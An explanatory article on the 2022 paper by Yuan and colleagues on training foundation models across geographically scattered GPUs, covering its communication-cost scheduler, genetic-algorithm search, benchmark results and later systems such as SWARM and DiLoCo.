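# Decentralized training of foundation models across slow networks: the 2022 paper by Yuan and colleagues

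## What problem did the paper set out to solve?

*Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments* (2022) is a machine-learning paper by Binhang Yuan, Yongjun He and seven co-authors about training foundation models. These are large models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Developers normally do this training in a data center, on hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) with very fast connections between them. Yuan and colleagues ask whether GPUs in different cities, connected only by slow and unequal links, could do the same work at a tolerable speed. They propose a scheduler, a program that assigns each part of the training to a GPU so that the heaviest traffic runs over the fastest links.

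Yuan and colleagues, who worked at ETH Zurich, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Meta AI, posted the first version on 2 June 2022 and the last revision on 21 June 2023. They presented the paper at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The organizers gave it an oral slot, which about 1.8% of submissions received, according to Together AI, in *NeurIPS 2022* (2022).

Together AI has a stake in the result. It supplied the computing for the paper, and several of the paper's authors helped found it. Its chief executive, Prakash (2023), in *Together’s $20M seed funding to build open-source AI and cloud platform*, recalls starting the company in 2022 with "Chris, Percy, Ce", who are Christopher Ré, Percy Liang and Ce Zhang, the last three names on the author list. The company's current profile, *Building the AI Native Cloud*, lists a fourth author, Tri Dao, as a founder, although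 Together AI (2023) introduced him as its new chief scientist only in July 2023. Prakash says the founders worried that the price of GPU clusters was concentrating foundation models in a few corporations. In November 2022 Together AI described its aim as a "decentralized cloud" that would connect the world's computing power, and named network bandwidth as the key bottleneck.

### Why one GPU cannot do it

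Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In each step, a GPU runs a batch of text through the model's layers (the forward pass) and measures the error. It then works back through the layers (the backward pass) to compute gradients, which give the direction in which to change each parameter. An optimizer then makes the changes.

Training takes far more memory than storing the finished model. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted 16 bytes per parameter under the usual method: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the higher-precision copy and running averages that the optimizer keeps. A model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore occupies 3 GB on its own but needs at least 24 GB in training. Activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next, take additional memory. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters,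 the same count gives 2.8 terabytes, or 35 times the memory of the largest NVIDIA GPU of 2021. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte figure, and Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, note that today's models, with up to trillions of parameters, far exceed a single GPU's memory.

Time is the other obstacle. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that training GPT-3 would take about 288 years on one V100, the NVIDIA GPU Yuan's team later used in its main tests.

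### Three ways to divide the work

GPUs that share a training run have to exchange data, so training speed depends partly on the links between them. A link's bandwidth is how much data it carries per second, measured here in gigabits per second (Gbps). Its latency is the delay before data starts to arrive, measured here in milliseconds. The time to send a message is roughly the latency plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth, so low bandwidth mainly slows large messages, while high latency adds up when messages are frequent.

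**Data parallelism** gives every GPU a copy of the model and a different share of the batch. After each batch, the GPUs average their gradients for every parameter so that all copies make the same update. With the common ring method, each of *N* GPUs sends and receives 2(*N*−1)/*N* times the size of the gradients. Together AI's *Releasing GPT-JT powered by open-source AI* (2022) reports that further training of a 6-billion-parameter model with four-way data parallelism would have moved 633 terabytes per machine. At 1 Gbps, communication alone would have taken 1,440 hours. Data-center networks typically run at 100 to 1,600 Gbps.

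**Pipeline parallelism** splits the model's layers into consecutive stages on different GPUs. It also splits the batch into micro-batches, which pass through the stages one after another. Each stage sends activations to the next stage in the forward pass and receives gradients back in the backward pass. For a micro-batch of *b* sequences, each *s* tokens long, in a model that represents a token by *h* numbers, the activations and gradients each contain *b* × *s* × *h* numbers. That size doesn't depend on how many layers a stage contains, so a GPU that holds more layers does more computing for the same traffic. However, GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. Narayanan and colleagues put this idle time at (*p*−1)/*m* of the ideal computing time, for *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, or about 11% for 8 stages and 64 micro-batches. The number of layers also limits the number of stages,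 so a run on many GPUs needs data parallelism as well.

**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer across several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the same matrix multiplication, and the GPUs then add up their partial results. For every micro-batch, they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, and the next computation cannot start until the sum arrives. With *t* GPUs, each one communicates 8*bsh*(*t*−1)/*t* numbers per layer. This slows training even inside a data center. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers this way, the GPUs ran at less than 5% of their peak speed.

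The formulas allow a comparison for a model of GPT-3's size (96 layers, 12,288 numbers per token, sequences of 2,048 tokens). The table assumes two bytes per number, one sequence per micro-batch and, for data and tensor parallelism, groups of eight GPUs. It ignores latency.

| Form | What crosses the link | How often | Volume per GPU | Time at 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients of all parameters | Once per batch | 613 GB | 82 minutes |
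| Pipeline | Activations, then their gradients | Once each way per micro-batch | 50 MB each way | 0.4 seconds each way |
| Tensor | Partial results of every layer | Four times per layer per micro-batch | 34 GB per micro-batch | 4.5 minutes per micro-batch |

The first row assumes a GPU that can hold all of GPT-3, which none can; one that held an eighth of the layers would need about ten minutes. The last row gives the time for one micro-batch, but a batch contains many. Narayanan and colleagues used batches of 1,536 sequences for GPT-3. If eight copies of the model shared such a batch, each copy would spend more than 14 hours on tensor-parallel traffic, while a link between two pipeline stages would be busy for little over a minute in each direction. This difference helps explain why Yuan, He and colleagues (2022) dropped tensor parallelism and built their system from data and pipeline parallelism.

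### Why the standard systems assumed a data center

Yuan and colleagues compare their system with Megatron and DeepSpeed, the leading systems of 2022 for training large models. For Megatron, NVIDIA's system, Narayanan and colleagues recommend using tensor parallelism inside a server, pipeline parallelism to spread the model over several servers, and data parallelism to add more GPUs. This rule depends on hardware like theirs, where each server had eight GPUs joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection, and eight 200 Gbps network cards. Training a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs used 13 terabytes per second of network capacity for data-parallel traffic alone, and they warned that slower links between servers would hinder scaling.

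The central technique in Microsoft's DeepSpeed library is ZeRO, a method developed by Rajbhandari's team. Ordinary data parallelism wastes memory because every GPU stores the same parameters, gradients and optimizer data. ZeRO gives each GPU only a slice of them. In its most thorough mode, a GPU collects the missing parameters from the others just before it computes a layer and discards them afterwards. Each GPU's memory use falls in proportion to the number of GPUs, while traffic rises by only 50% over ordinary data parallelism. This is a good trade-off inside a data center. Over the internet, however, bandwidth is the scarcest resource, and ZeRO uses more of it and makes the GPUs wait on the network at every layer.

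Both systems also rely on collective operations, in which a group of GPUs exchanges data and the slowest connection limits the speed. Yuan and colleagues point out that the usual software for these operations is designed for near-identical links and performs poorly when there is a straggler. In *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) had already found that adding one low-bandwidth participant to a conventional system could slow training by orders of magnitude.

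Megatron also had nothing like the paper's scheduler. There is little to schedule in a uniform network, because it hardly matters which server holds which stage.

### The case for using scattered GPUs

Yuan and colleagues wanted to reduce the cost of training foundation models. They put a single GPT-3 training run at about $4 million on rented cloud GPUs. Together AI gives $4.6 million for the same run, assuming the GPUs reach half their peak speed. Yuan and colleagues contrasted this cost with the number of GPUs in the world, citing 101 million shipped in the last quarter of 2021.

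The second figure, from the market analysts Jon Peddie Research, is less significant than it seems because it includes integrated graphics, the modest units built into ordinary computer processors, as Dow notes in *Q4’21 sees a nominal rise in GPU and PC shipments quarter-to-quarter*. Intel, whose products were mostly of this kind, had 62% of the market, as Tom's Hardware reported in *JPR*, and only about 13 million of the units were standalone graphics cards for desktop computers. Together AI adds that power and cooling for a privately owned GPU can cost 50 to 100 times less than renting a similar one at the cheapest cloud rates, but this comparison leaves out what the owner paid for the card.

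Folding@home is the better argument, because it shows that people will lend their machines. The project uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. According to a count cited by Diskin and colleagues, more than 700,000 volunteers were giving it 2.43 exaFLOPS, or 2.43 billion billion operations per second, in April 2020. But this work suits volunteers' computers better than training does. Ryabinin and Gusev (2020), in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, explain that each Folding@home task is an independent simulation, and a computer contacts the server only to hand in its result. GPUs that train one model together must exchange large amounts of data throughout.

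### What earlier projects had managed

Ryabinin and Gusev tried to get around this by changing the model. They designed their system, Learning@home, for home connections of 100 megabits per second and latencies of 20 to 250 milliseconds, with 5 to 20% of the computers failing at least once a day. They built the network from many small "experts" on different machines, and each input was processed by only a few of them, so losing one machine did little harm. The method could train models too large for any one participant's memory, but it required this kind of model, and they tested it only in simulation.

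DeDLOC, a system by Diskin and colleagues, trained a conventional model using data parallelism. Participants accumulated gradients at their own pace and exchanged them only after the group had processed a very large batch. The method adapted to unequal computers and connections and kept working as people joined and left. Forty participants used it to train a language model together. However, every computer that calculated gradients had to run the entire model, which limited the model's size. Rajbhandari and colleagues reported that plain data parallelism on a 32 GB GPU runs out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

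Larger models of the ordinary kind had to be split between machines, and nobody had shown how to do that over slow, uneven links. Yuan and colleagues call theirs the first study to try it for foundation models. Epoch AI reports in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* that most decentralized training still relies on data parallelism, although a few groups now split the model so that GPUs with little memory can take part. Splitting a model also means that training stops if one machine in the chain drops out, a problem Ryabinin and Gusev had raised in 2020. Yuan and colleagues address the slow links and leave dropouts to future work.

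### What "heterogeneous" means in the title

The "heterogeneous environment" in the paper's title is a network whose connections differ in bandwidth and latency. The phrase can also suggest a mixture of gaming cards, workstations and servers, and Together AI encouraged that reading when it wrote of "heterogeneous GPU hardware" in November 2022. Yuan and colleagues measured connections between cloud data centers and found 1.14 Gbps and 14 milliseconds between London and Frankfurt, but 0.34 Gbps and 238 milliseconds between London and Seoul. Distance did not reliably predict bandwidth. London had 1.05 Gbps to Ohio but only 0.36 Gbps to Virginia, although latency to Virginia was slightly lower.

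The scheduler assumes that every GPU computes at the same speed, and the main tests used 64 V100s. Yuan and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and suggest giving faster GPUs more of the work, but they did not implement that. DeDLOC, a year earlier, had already allowed for computers of different speeds. "Decentralized" here means that the GPUs are in different places. The work can still be planned centrally, and the scheduler needs measurements of every network link before it can assign any.

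## How does the scheduler decide which GPU does what?

Yuan and colleagues' scheduler uses a genetic algorithm to search for the assignment of work to GPUs with the lowest estimated communication time. It bases the estimates on network measurements.

### Tasklets and the network map

A tasklet, the unit of work, is the forward and backward computation of one pipeline stage on one micro-batch. Tasklets for neighboring stages of the same micro-batch exchange pipeline traffic, and tasklets for the same stage but different micro-batches exchange data-parallel traffic.

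It helps to picture the assignment as a grid. Each row is a pipeline, a complete copy of the model running from the first stage to the last. Each column contains the GPUs that hold the same stage, which form a data-parallel group. With *p* stages and *r* copies, the grid has *p* × *r* cells. The scheduler puts exactly one GPU in each cell, so *p* × *r* must equal *N*, the number of GPUs. For example, 64 GPUs and eight stages give eight copies. The scheduler takes *p* and *r* as given and decides only which GPU goes where. (The paper's notation treats each row's share of the batch as a single micro-batch, although in practice a row processes many.)

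Two *N* × *N* matrices describe the network, one listing the latency between every pair of GPUs and the other the bandwidth. The two directions of a link can differ, so the scheduler uses their average, because training sends the same amount of data each way. This underestimates the transfer time when the two bandwidths differ. Sending a gigabit at 1 Gbps and another back at 0.1 Gbps takes 11 seconds, but the average bandwidth of 0.55 Gbps gives 3.6 seconds. The error would matter most for home connections, which often upload far more slowly than they download.

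### The cost of exchanging gradients

The first part of the estimate covers data parallelism. The GPUs in a group divide their gradients into *r* equal pieces, and each GPU takes charge of one piece. It collects the others' versions of that piece, adds them up and sends the result back to everyone. If *g* is the volume of gradients for one stage, and α and β are the latency and bandwidth between two GPUs, then:

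> data cost of a group = max over GPUs *d* in the group of Σ 2 × (α + *g* / (*r* × β))

The sum (Σ) runs over every other GPU in the group, and the factor of 2 accounts for the two rounds of sending. The formula takes the maximum because the group has to wait for its slowest member.

If a group of three GPUs in London, Frankfurt and Seoul has 10 gigabits of gradients to exchange, London would need about 26 seconds on the measured links and Frankfurt about 25. Seoul has a slow link to both and would need 39, so the group takes 39 seconds. All groups exchange gradients at the same time, so the exchange for the whole assignment takes as long as the slowest group.

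### The cost of passing activations

The pipeline cost is harder to calculate, because it depends on which GPUs in one group talk to which GPUs in the next. Each GPU needs exactly one partner in the neighboring group, the one that handles the next stage for the same row. A complete set of such pairs is called a perfect matching. If *a* is the volume of activations that one GPU sends to its partner, then:

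> pipeline cost between two groups = min over matchings of (max over matched pairs of 2 × (α + *a* / β))

The factor of 2 accounts for sending activations forward and gradients back. The formula takes the slowest pair in each matching and picks the matching whose slowest pair is fastest. An algorithm can find this matching in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the groups. One way is to set a limit on the communication time of a link, check whether a perfect matching exists among the links under that limit, and lower the limit until no perfect matching exists.

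The scheduler now has a cost for every pair of groups and must choose the order of the groups in the pipeline. This is an open-loop travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route that visits every city once without returning to the start. The groups are the cities, the matching costs are the distances, and the length of the shortest route is the pipeline cost. The problem is hard in general, but eight groups have only 20,160 distinct orders, so a computer can check them all.

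The total estimate is the data cost plus the pipeline cost. It leaves out computing time, which is the same for every assignment if all GPUs are equally fast. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same formula, latency plus size divided by bandwidth, for volunteers' machines, but adds each machine's computing time because the machines differ in speed.

The estimate can also overstate the delay, because it adds up the slowest pair at each step. If one row has a slow link between stages 1 and 2 and another has one between stages 2 and 3, the formula counts both, although no micro-batch crosses both. The formula also treats each pair of GPUs as having its own bandwidth, so it leaves out the slowdown when several GPUs share one internet connection. These problems may not matter much if the estimate still ranks assignments in roughly the right order.

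### A worked example with four cities

Suppose London, Ireland, Tokyo and Seoul each have one GPU, and the model is split into two stages, with two copies of each. Let the gradients for each stage be 10 gigabits and the activations for each row 30 gigabits. These illustrative volumes are realistic. At two bytes per number, half the gradients of a model with 1.3 billion parameters come to 10.4 gigabits. If the model represents each token by 2,048 numbers, 30 gigabits of activations correspond to about 450 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

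The table applies the formulas to the links Yuan and colleagues measured. The last two columns give the time each link would take to carry gradients within a group or activations between groups.

| Link | Latency | Bandwidth | Gradients | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London–Ireland | 12 ms | 1.09 Gbps | 9.2 s | 55.1 s |
| Tokyo–Seoul | 34 ms | 1.10 Gbps | 9.2 s | 54.6 s |
| Ireland–Tokyo | 199 ms | 0.465 Gbps | 21.9 s | 129.4 s |
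| London–Tokyo | 210 ms | 0.366 Gbps | 27.7 s | 164.4 s |
| London–Seoul | 238 ms | 0.342 Gbps | 29.7 s | 175.9 s |
| Ireland–Seoul | 228 ms | 0.335 Gbps | 30.3 s | 179.6 s |

With messages this large, latency hardly matters.

Four GPUs can form two groups of two in only three ways. One is to group neighbors, London with Ireland and Tokyo with Seoul. Gradients then cross only fast links and take 9.2 seconds, but every activation has to travel between a GPU in Europe and one in Asia. The slower pair takes 179.6 seconds if London is paired with Tokyo and Ireland with Seoul, and 175.9 seconds if London is paired with Seoul and Ireland with Tokyo. The scheduler would pick the second pairing, which brings the total for this grouping to 185.1 seconds.

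Grouping distant cities works much better:

| Groups that share a stage | Gradients | Pairs that pass activations | Activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London + Ireland, Tokyo + Seoul | 9.2 s | London–Seoul, Ireland–Tokyo | 175.9 s | 185.1 s |
| London + Seoul, Ireland + Tokyo | 29.7 s | London–Ireland, Seoul–Tokyo | 55.1 s | 84.8 s |
| London + Tokyo, Ireland + Seoul | 30.3 s | London–Ireland, Tokyo–Seoul | 55.1 s | 85.4 s |

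If London and Seoul form one group and Ireland and Tokyo form the other, sending gradients takes about 20 seconds longer, but sending activations takes about 120 seconds less because they now use the two fast links. The order of the groups doesn't matter in this example because two groups form the same pipeline whichever comes first.

The best grouping depends on the volumes of gradients and activations. With 30 gigabits of gradients and 10 of activations, grouping neighbors would be fastest, taking 87 seconds compared with 107 and 108 for the other two groupings. A fixed rule such as "put nearby GPUs in the same group" would choose a slower grouping for some models and batch sizes, so the scheduler has to calculate the communication time in each case.

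### Why the scheduler has to search

Checking every grouping is easy for four GPUs but impossible for 64, which can be divided into eight groups of eight in about 4.5 × 10^47 ways. Many of these are equivalent if several GPUs are in the same city and have identical links, but far too many different ones remain. In a data center, links come in only a few speeds, so most assignments belong to large classes whose members are equally fast. Earlier schedulers could use this to find good answers in polynomial time. Yuan and colleagues couldn't, because nearly every link between cities on their network was different.

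Dividing a network into equal groups so that communication takes the least time is a balanced graph partitioning problem. This problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Yuan and colleagues therefore used a hybrid genetic algorithm, which looks for a good solution without guaranteeing the best one. The algorithm searches only over possible groupings. For each candidate grouping, the scheduler works out the matchings and the order of the groups as described above.

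The search starts with a population of candidate groupings. It picks two parents at random and combines their group assignments into an offspring. A local search then improves the offspring by swapping GPUs between groups. If the result has a lower estimated communication time than the worst grouping in the population, it replaces that grouping, and the process repeats.

Yuan and colleagues combine parents using the method from Kang and Moon's *A Hybrid Genetic Algorithm for Multiway Graph Partitioning* (2000). It represents each grouping as a string that lists each node's group number in order. Group numbers are arbitrary, and one parent's group 1 may be almost the same as the other's group 5, so the algorithm first renumbers the second parent's groups to match the first's as closely as possible. It then cuts both strings at five points and joins alternate segments from the two. The offspring's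 groups usually have unequal sizes, so the algorithm moves nodes between groups, starting at a random point in the string, until the sizes are equal again. This also adds some random variation.

Combining parents gives better solutions than local search alone, at least on the standard version of the problem. Kang and Moon started local search from 135 random groupings so that it had about the same computing time as their genetic algorithm, and the genetic algorithm found significantly better solutions. However, they measured cost as the number of connections between groups, and the cost that Yuan and colleagues use behaves differently.

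### Which GPUs to swap

The usual method for the local search is the Kernighan-Lin algorithm. Kernighan and Lin's *An Efficient Heuristic Procedure for Partitioning Graphs* (1970) gives the example of placing electronic components on circuit cards with as few connections between cards as possible. The algorithm estimates how much swapping two nodes from different groups would reduce the total weight of the links between groups, then makes the most promising swaps.

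The Kernighan-Lin rule suits circuit cards, because every connection between cards adds to the cost. In pipeline training, most links between groups carry no data. With 64 GPUs in eight groups of eight, there are 1,792 links between groups, but the pipeline uses only 56 of them, eight between each pair of neighboring stages. A swap that improves only the other 1,736 counts as a gain under Kernighan-Lin but saves no time. The time for data-parallel communication isn't a sum over links either, since it depends on the slowest GPU in the slowest group. Yuan and colleagues found that following the Kernighan-Lin rule did not reliably reduce training time.

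Their own rule uses only the fastest link in each group. A fast link is wasted inside a group that has to wait for a slow one anyway. In the earlier example with Seoul, the group's fastest link is between London and Frankfurt. It has no effect on the 39 seconds the group takes, which come entirely from Seoul's two slow links. If the London GPU swaps places with one in Ireland, the time hardly changes, at 39.4 seconds. But London and Frankfurt are now in different groups, so the fast link between them can carry activations.

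For any two groups, the rule takes the two GPUs at the ends of the fastest link in each and considers the four possible swaps between them. The estimated benefit for each GPU that moves is:

> average cost of its links to the group it joins − cost of its fast link to the partner it leaves behind

The average stands for the pipeline communication time the GPU could expect before the swap, and the fast link stands for the time after it. The rule adds the benefits to both GPUs. It can also move several GPUs at once in a cycle, an idea from Kang and Moon. For example, one GPU goes from group 1 to group 2, another from group 2 to group 3, and a third from group 3 to group 1. The groups stay the same size, and a GPU can reach a distant group without a series of pairwise swaps.

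The estimate is still rough. If the search in the four-city example starts by grouping neighbors, each of the four possible swaps leads to one of the two good groupings and cuts communication time by more than half. But the rule gives the highest score to swapping London with Seoul, which leads to the grouping that takes 85.4 seconds rather than the best one, which takes 84.8. Kernighan-Lin makes the same choice. The two rules barely differ on a network this small, and Yuan and colleagues' evidence for theirs comes from tests with 64 GPUs, where it found assignments with clearly lower communication times. The example also shows why the scheduler needs a population of candidates and a full calculation of communication time in addition to the swap rule.

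It is uncertain how close the search comes to the true optimum. Blagoev and colleagues treat its result as the optimal arrangement. In their simulated network of 18 nodes without failures, it processed a micro-batch in about 13% less time than their own method. But a genetic algorithm can get stuck before reaching the best solution. *HexGen-2* (2025) tested one on the related problem of placing a model on unequal GPUs to answer users' requests. Swaps guided by an analysis of the bottlenecks found better assignments within two minutes, while the genetic algorithm settled on poorer ones. That algorithm was different and had a different goal, so the result doesn't show that the 2022 scheduler has the same weakness. But it suggests there may be room for improvement, as Yuan and colleagues expected.

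Blagoev and colleagues also object that the search is slow and centralized. Its running time grows steeply with the number of GPUs. A slow search is reasonable for a training run that lasts weeks on a stable network, because the scheduler runs once and its plan applies to every batch. It becomes a serious problem if GPUs join and leave during training, since each change can make the plan obsolete.

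### Doing several things at once

Even with a good assignment, GPUs spend a lot of time waiting if each one receives data, computes and sends in turn. Yuan and colleagues let these three activities overlap. Each pipeline stage has a slot for receiving, one for computing and one for sending, and each slot runs in its own CUDA stream. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, and a stream is a queue of operations that can run alongside other queues. While a GPU computes on one micro-batch, it can receive the next one and send the results of the previous one.

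Suppose a GPU needs two seconds to receive a micro-batch, one to compute and two to send. One after another, these steps take five seconds per micro-batch. If they overlap fully, the GPU finishes a micro-batch every two seconds once the pipeline is full, because the longest step determines the rate. Together AI describes this as hiding communication behind computation, though on a slow network communication is usually the longest step, and the computation happens while data is being transferred. Overlap can't make a GPU faster than its links allow, so the choice of links still matters.

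### Why the training result stays the same

The scheduler and the overlap change where and when data travels, but not how much. In the four-city example, each of the three groupings moves 160 gigabits per batch, of which 40 are gradients and 120 are activations and their gradients. The best grouping is faster only because more of this traffic uses fast links. In *Accommodating LLM Service over Heterogeneous Computational Resources*, Yuan (2024) therefore treats compression, which does reduce the traffic, separately from scheduling.

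Together, the GPUs perform the same calculations on the same data under any assignment, so the scheduler's choice doesn't change what the model learns. Methods that compress data or synchronize less often can change it, so their developers have to show that quality doesn't suffer. Yuan and colleagues could instead compare systems by speed alone, and they used partial training runs to confirm that the intermediate results matched. However, scheduling can't compensate for a network in which every link is slow.

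## What did the tests show, and which gaps has later work filled?

Yuan and colleagues timed training steps on 64 V100 GPUs in five network settings. With the GPUs spread over eight regions of the world, their system ran up to 4.8 times faster than Megatron and 3.6 times faster than DeepSpeed, but still 1.7 to 3.5 times slower than those systems in a data center. They did not address machines that fail or leave, or a mix of GPU types, and they did not train a model to completion. Later projects have worked on all three problems.

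### The five networks

Yuan and colleagues used real GPUs but simulated the distance between them in the geographically scattered settings. They rented machines in nine of Amazon's cloud regions, connected them through their own virtual private network, and measured the latency and bandwidth of each connection. They then imposed these values on the links between the 64 GPUs.

| Setting | Faster links | Slower links |
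|---|---|---|
| One data center, eight servers | 1,200 Gbps inside a server | 25 Gbps between servers |
| One data center, cheaper "spot" machines | 100 Gbps inside a four-GPU server | 10 Gbps between servers |
| Ohio and Virginia, 32 GPUs each | 10 Gbps inside a site | 1.12 Gbps, 10 ms between sites |
| Four US regions | 2 Gbps, 5 ms inside a region | 1.0–1.3 Gbps, 10–70 ms between regions |
| Eight regions on three continents | 2 Gbps, 5 ms inside a region | 0.3–1.3 Gbps, 10–250 ms between regions |

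(The spot machines that Yuan and colleagues list add up to 48 GPUs, not 64. They don't explain the difference.)

The tests used the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which has 24 layers, and deeper variants with 32 and 40 layers. Batch sizes ranged from 1,024 to 4,096. Yuan and colleagues ran every benchmark three times, and the results varied by less than 5%.

Yuan and colleagues also tuned the competing systems. For Megatron, they tried every combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism with up to eight GPUs in each dimension. Tensor parallelism helped only in the first setting. In all the others, eight pipeline stages and eight copies of the model worked best. For DeepSpeed, the most thorough mode of ZeRO was much slower than pipeline parallelism combined with a lighter mode, so they reported whichever did better.

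### How large the speedup was

The 4.8-fold speedup over Megatron comes from the worldwide setting, where links were slowest and most unequal. In the other four settings, the system was 1.2 to 2.5 times faster than its competitors.

The comparison with data-center training is less certain. Yuan and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.7 to 3.5 times in the introduction and the detailed results, but 1.7 to 2.3 times at the start of their evaluation. They don't explain the difference, and the wider range is safer to quote. The slowdown was smallest for deep models and large batches. Larger batches add computation without adding gradient traffic, just as more layers per GPU add computation without adding activation traffic.

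The data center in this comparison also had only 25 Gbps connections for its servers, while Narayanan and colleagues had already used servers with eight 200 Gbps network cards each. The slowdown would probably have been larger compared with a cluster like theirs.

### What the scheduler contributed

Megatron has no method for assigning work to specific GPUs on an uneven network, so Yuan and colleagues placed its work at random. The 4.8-fold speedup therefore comes from both better placement and software improvements, such as overlapping communication with computation.

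To separate the scheduler's effect from that of the rest of the system, Yuan and colleagues switched off the scheduler and ran their system on the same three random layouts they had given Megatron. The system was up to 2.7 times faster with the scheduler on. Since the software and GPUs were the same, this difference comes from placement alone. If the 4.8-fold speedup over Megatron and the 2.7-fold speedup from the scheduler were measured with the same model and batch size, the rest of the system accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

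Random placement is a weak baseline, though. An engineer who knew where the GPUs were would at least try keeping each pipeline, or each data-parallel group, within one region. Yuan and colleagues report no test against such a layout, so it isn't clear how much of the 2.7-fold speedup requires a genetic algorithm. Their comparison with the Kernighan-Lin swap rule doesn't settle this, because it used estimated communication times rather than measured training speeds.

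### A run between two real sites

Yuan and colleagues also ran the system without artificial limits, on 32 A40 GPUs rented from the cloud company FluidStack. The GPUs were at two sites, one in the middle of the United States and one in the east. The system reached 27.4% of the GPUs' combined peak speed on the 40-layer variant of the small model, 26.4% on a model with 6.7 billion parameters and 29.7% on one with 13 billion.

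This is better evidence than the simulation provided that the software works over long distances, and it covers models up to ten times larger. But the network was much easier to train over. The link between the two sites had a latency of 22 milliseconds and a bandwidth of nearly 4 Gbps, more than ten times that of the slowest link in the worldwide setting. With only two sites, scheduling was also much simpler.

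The run was still far from training a large model. At the speed these 32 GPUs reached, training the 13-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, the number OpenAI used for GPT-3, would take about six months. This assumes that training takes six operations per parameter per token, a common estimate.

### When machines fail or leave

The 2022 system is designed for GPUs that all stay online and links that all keep their speed. Yuan and colleagues suggested saving the model periodically so that training could restart after a failure. Restarting is tolerable if failures are rare, but they are not rare on volunteers' machines, and losing one GPU breaks the whole pipeline it belongs to.

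*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed pipelines with temporary ones. Several machines serve each stage, and any of them can pass its output to any machine in the next stage. Programs called trainers choose the route for each micro-batch and send more work to faster machines. If a machine doesn't respond, the trainer stops using it for a while and sends the micro-batch to another machine in the same stage. New machines download the current parameters from those already serving their stage. When one stage loses too many machines, others move over from a stage with spare capacity. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working machine.

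SWARM steers traffic toward good links without measuring them all or keeping a central map of the network. Nearby machines respond faster, so a trainer sends them more work. But each trainer optimizes only its own next step, so the overall arrangement may be far from the best one.

Ryabinin and colleagues also explain why slow links become less of a problem as models grow. In a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, doubling how many numbers represent each token doubles the traffic between stages but roughly quadruples most of the computing. They call this the square-cube law. Using SWARM and 8-bit compression, they trained a one-billion-parameter language model on low-power T4 GPUs with less than 200 megabits per second of bandwidth. The model reused its layers, so it did about as much computing as an ordinary model with 13 billion parameters.

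SWARM copes less well with a crash during the backward pass. Blagoev and colleagues point out that it has to restart the micro-batch from the first stage, even though the micro-batch has already been through the whole model. In their own system, Go With The Flow, each micro-batch carries a list of the machines it has visited. If one of them crashes, the system finds the nearest working machines before and after it and connects them through a spare, which preserves most of the finished work. Machines also negotiate routes with their neighbors to reduce the total delay, and new machines join whichever stage is slowing down the others. In tests against SWARM with models of 300 million and 7 billion parameters, Go With The Flow cut training time by up to 40% or 45% (Blagoev and colleagues give both figures).

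### GPUs of different speeds

Yuan later worked on unequal GPUs, which the 2022 scheduler had left out. He co-wrote *FlashFlex* (2024), later renamed *HexiScale*, on training large language models with GPUs of different types. Some of his other papers on mixed GPUs, including *HexGen* and *HexGen-2*, deal with inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. *Parallax* (2025), which describes another inference system for scattered machines, cites both. Inference has no gradients to exchange and no optimizer data to store, so the HexGen methods would need further work before they could be used for training.

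SWARM assigns work according to each machine's speed, so one that works twice as fast gets twice as many micro-batches. The company Pluralis built on this method for a public training run with consumer GPUs and found a weakness in it. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that a gaming card like NVIDIA's 3090 could process a batch in 0.04 to 0.07 seconds, while a T4 needed 0.25 to 0.35. SWARM gave new machines work first to find out how fast they were. When slow machines kept joining and leaving, they repeatedly took work from fast ones, which slowed the whole run. Pluralis fixed this by moving new machines to the back of the queue.

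### Sending less data

SWARM's routing and the 2022 scheduler both choose better paths for training traffic, and the other option is to reduce that traffic.

*Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Compression with Guarantees*, a companion paper that shares six of the 2022 paper's nine authors, takes this approach. Its method compresses the changes in activations instead of the activations themselves. When a text comes up again in a later pass over the data, a GPU sends only how the text's activations have changed since the last pass. The method suits fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, because fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset. Ryabinin and colleagues report that the method allowed fast fine-tuning of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters over slow links.

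DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", reduces the other kind of traffic, the exchange of gradients. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2023, and it works as follows:

1. Each site starts with a copy of the same model and trains it on its own share of the data for *H* steps, without contacting the others.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result, called an outer gradient, sums up everything the site learned in those steps.
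3. The sites average their outer gradients.
4. A second optimizer uses the average to update the shared model, and the sites start again from there.

The second optimizer uses momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward. This gives a much better model than simply averaging the parameters.

In the four-city example, scheduling left the traffic at 160 gigabits per batch. If each city could instead hold the whole model and used DiLoCo with *H* = 100, no activations would travel between cities. The cities would exchange about 120 gigabits of outer gradients once every 100 batches, an average of 1.2 gigabits per batch.

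DiLoCo has two drawbacks. Each site needs enough memory for the entire model, so it usually has to be a server or a cluster rather than a single GPU. The copies of the model also drift apart between exchanges, which changes the calculation, so developers have to check the quality of the resulting model.

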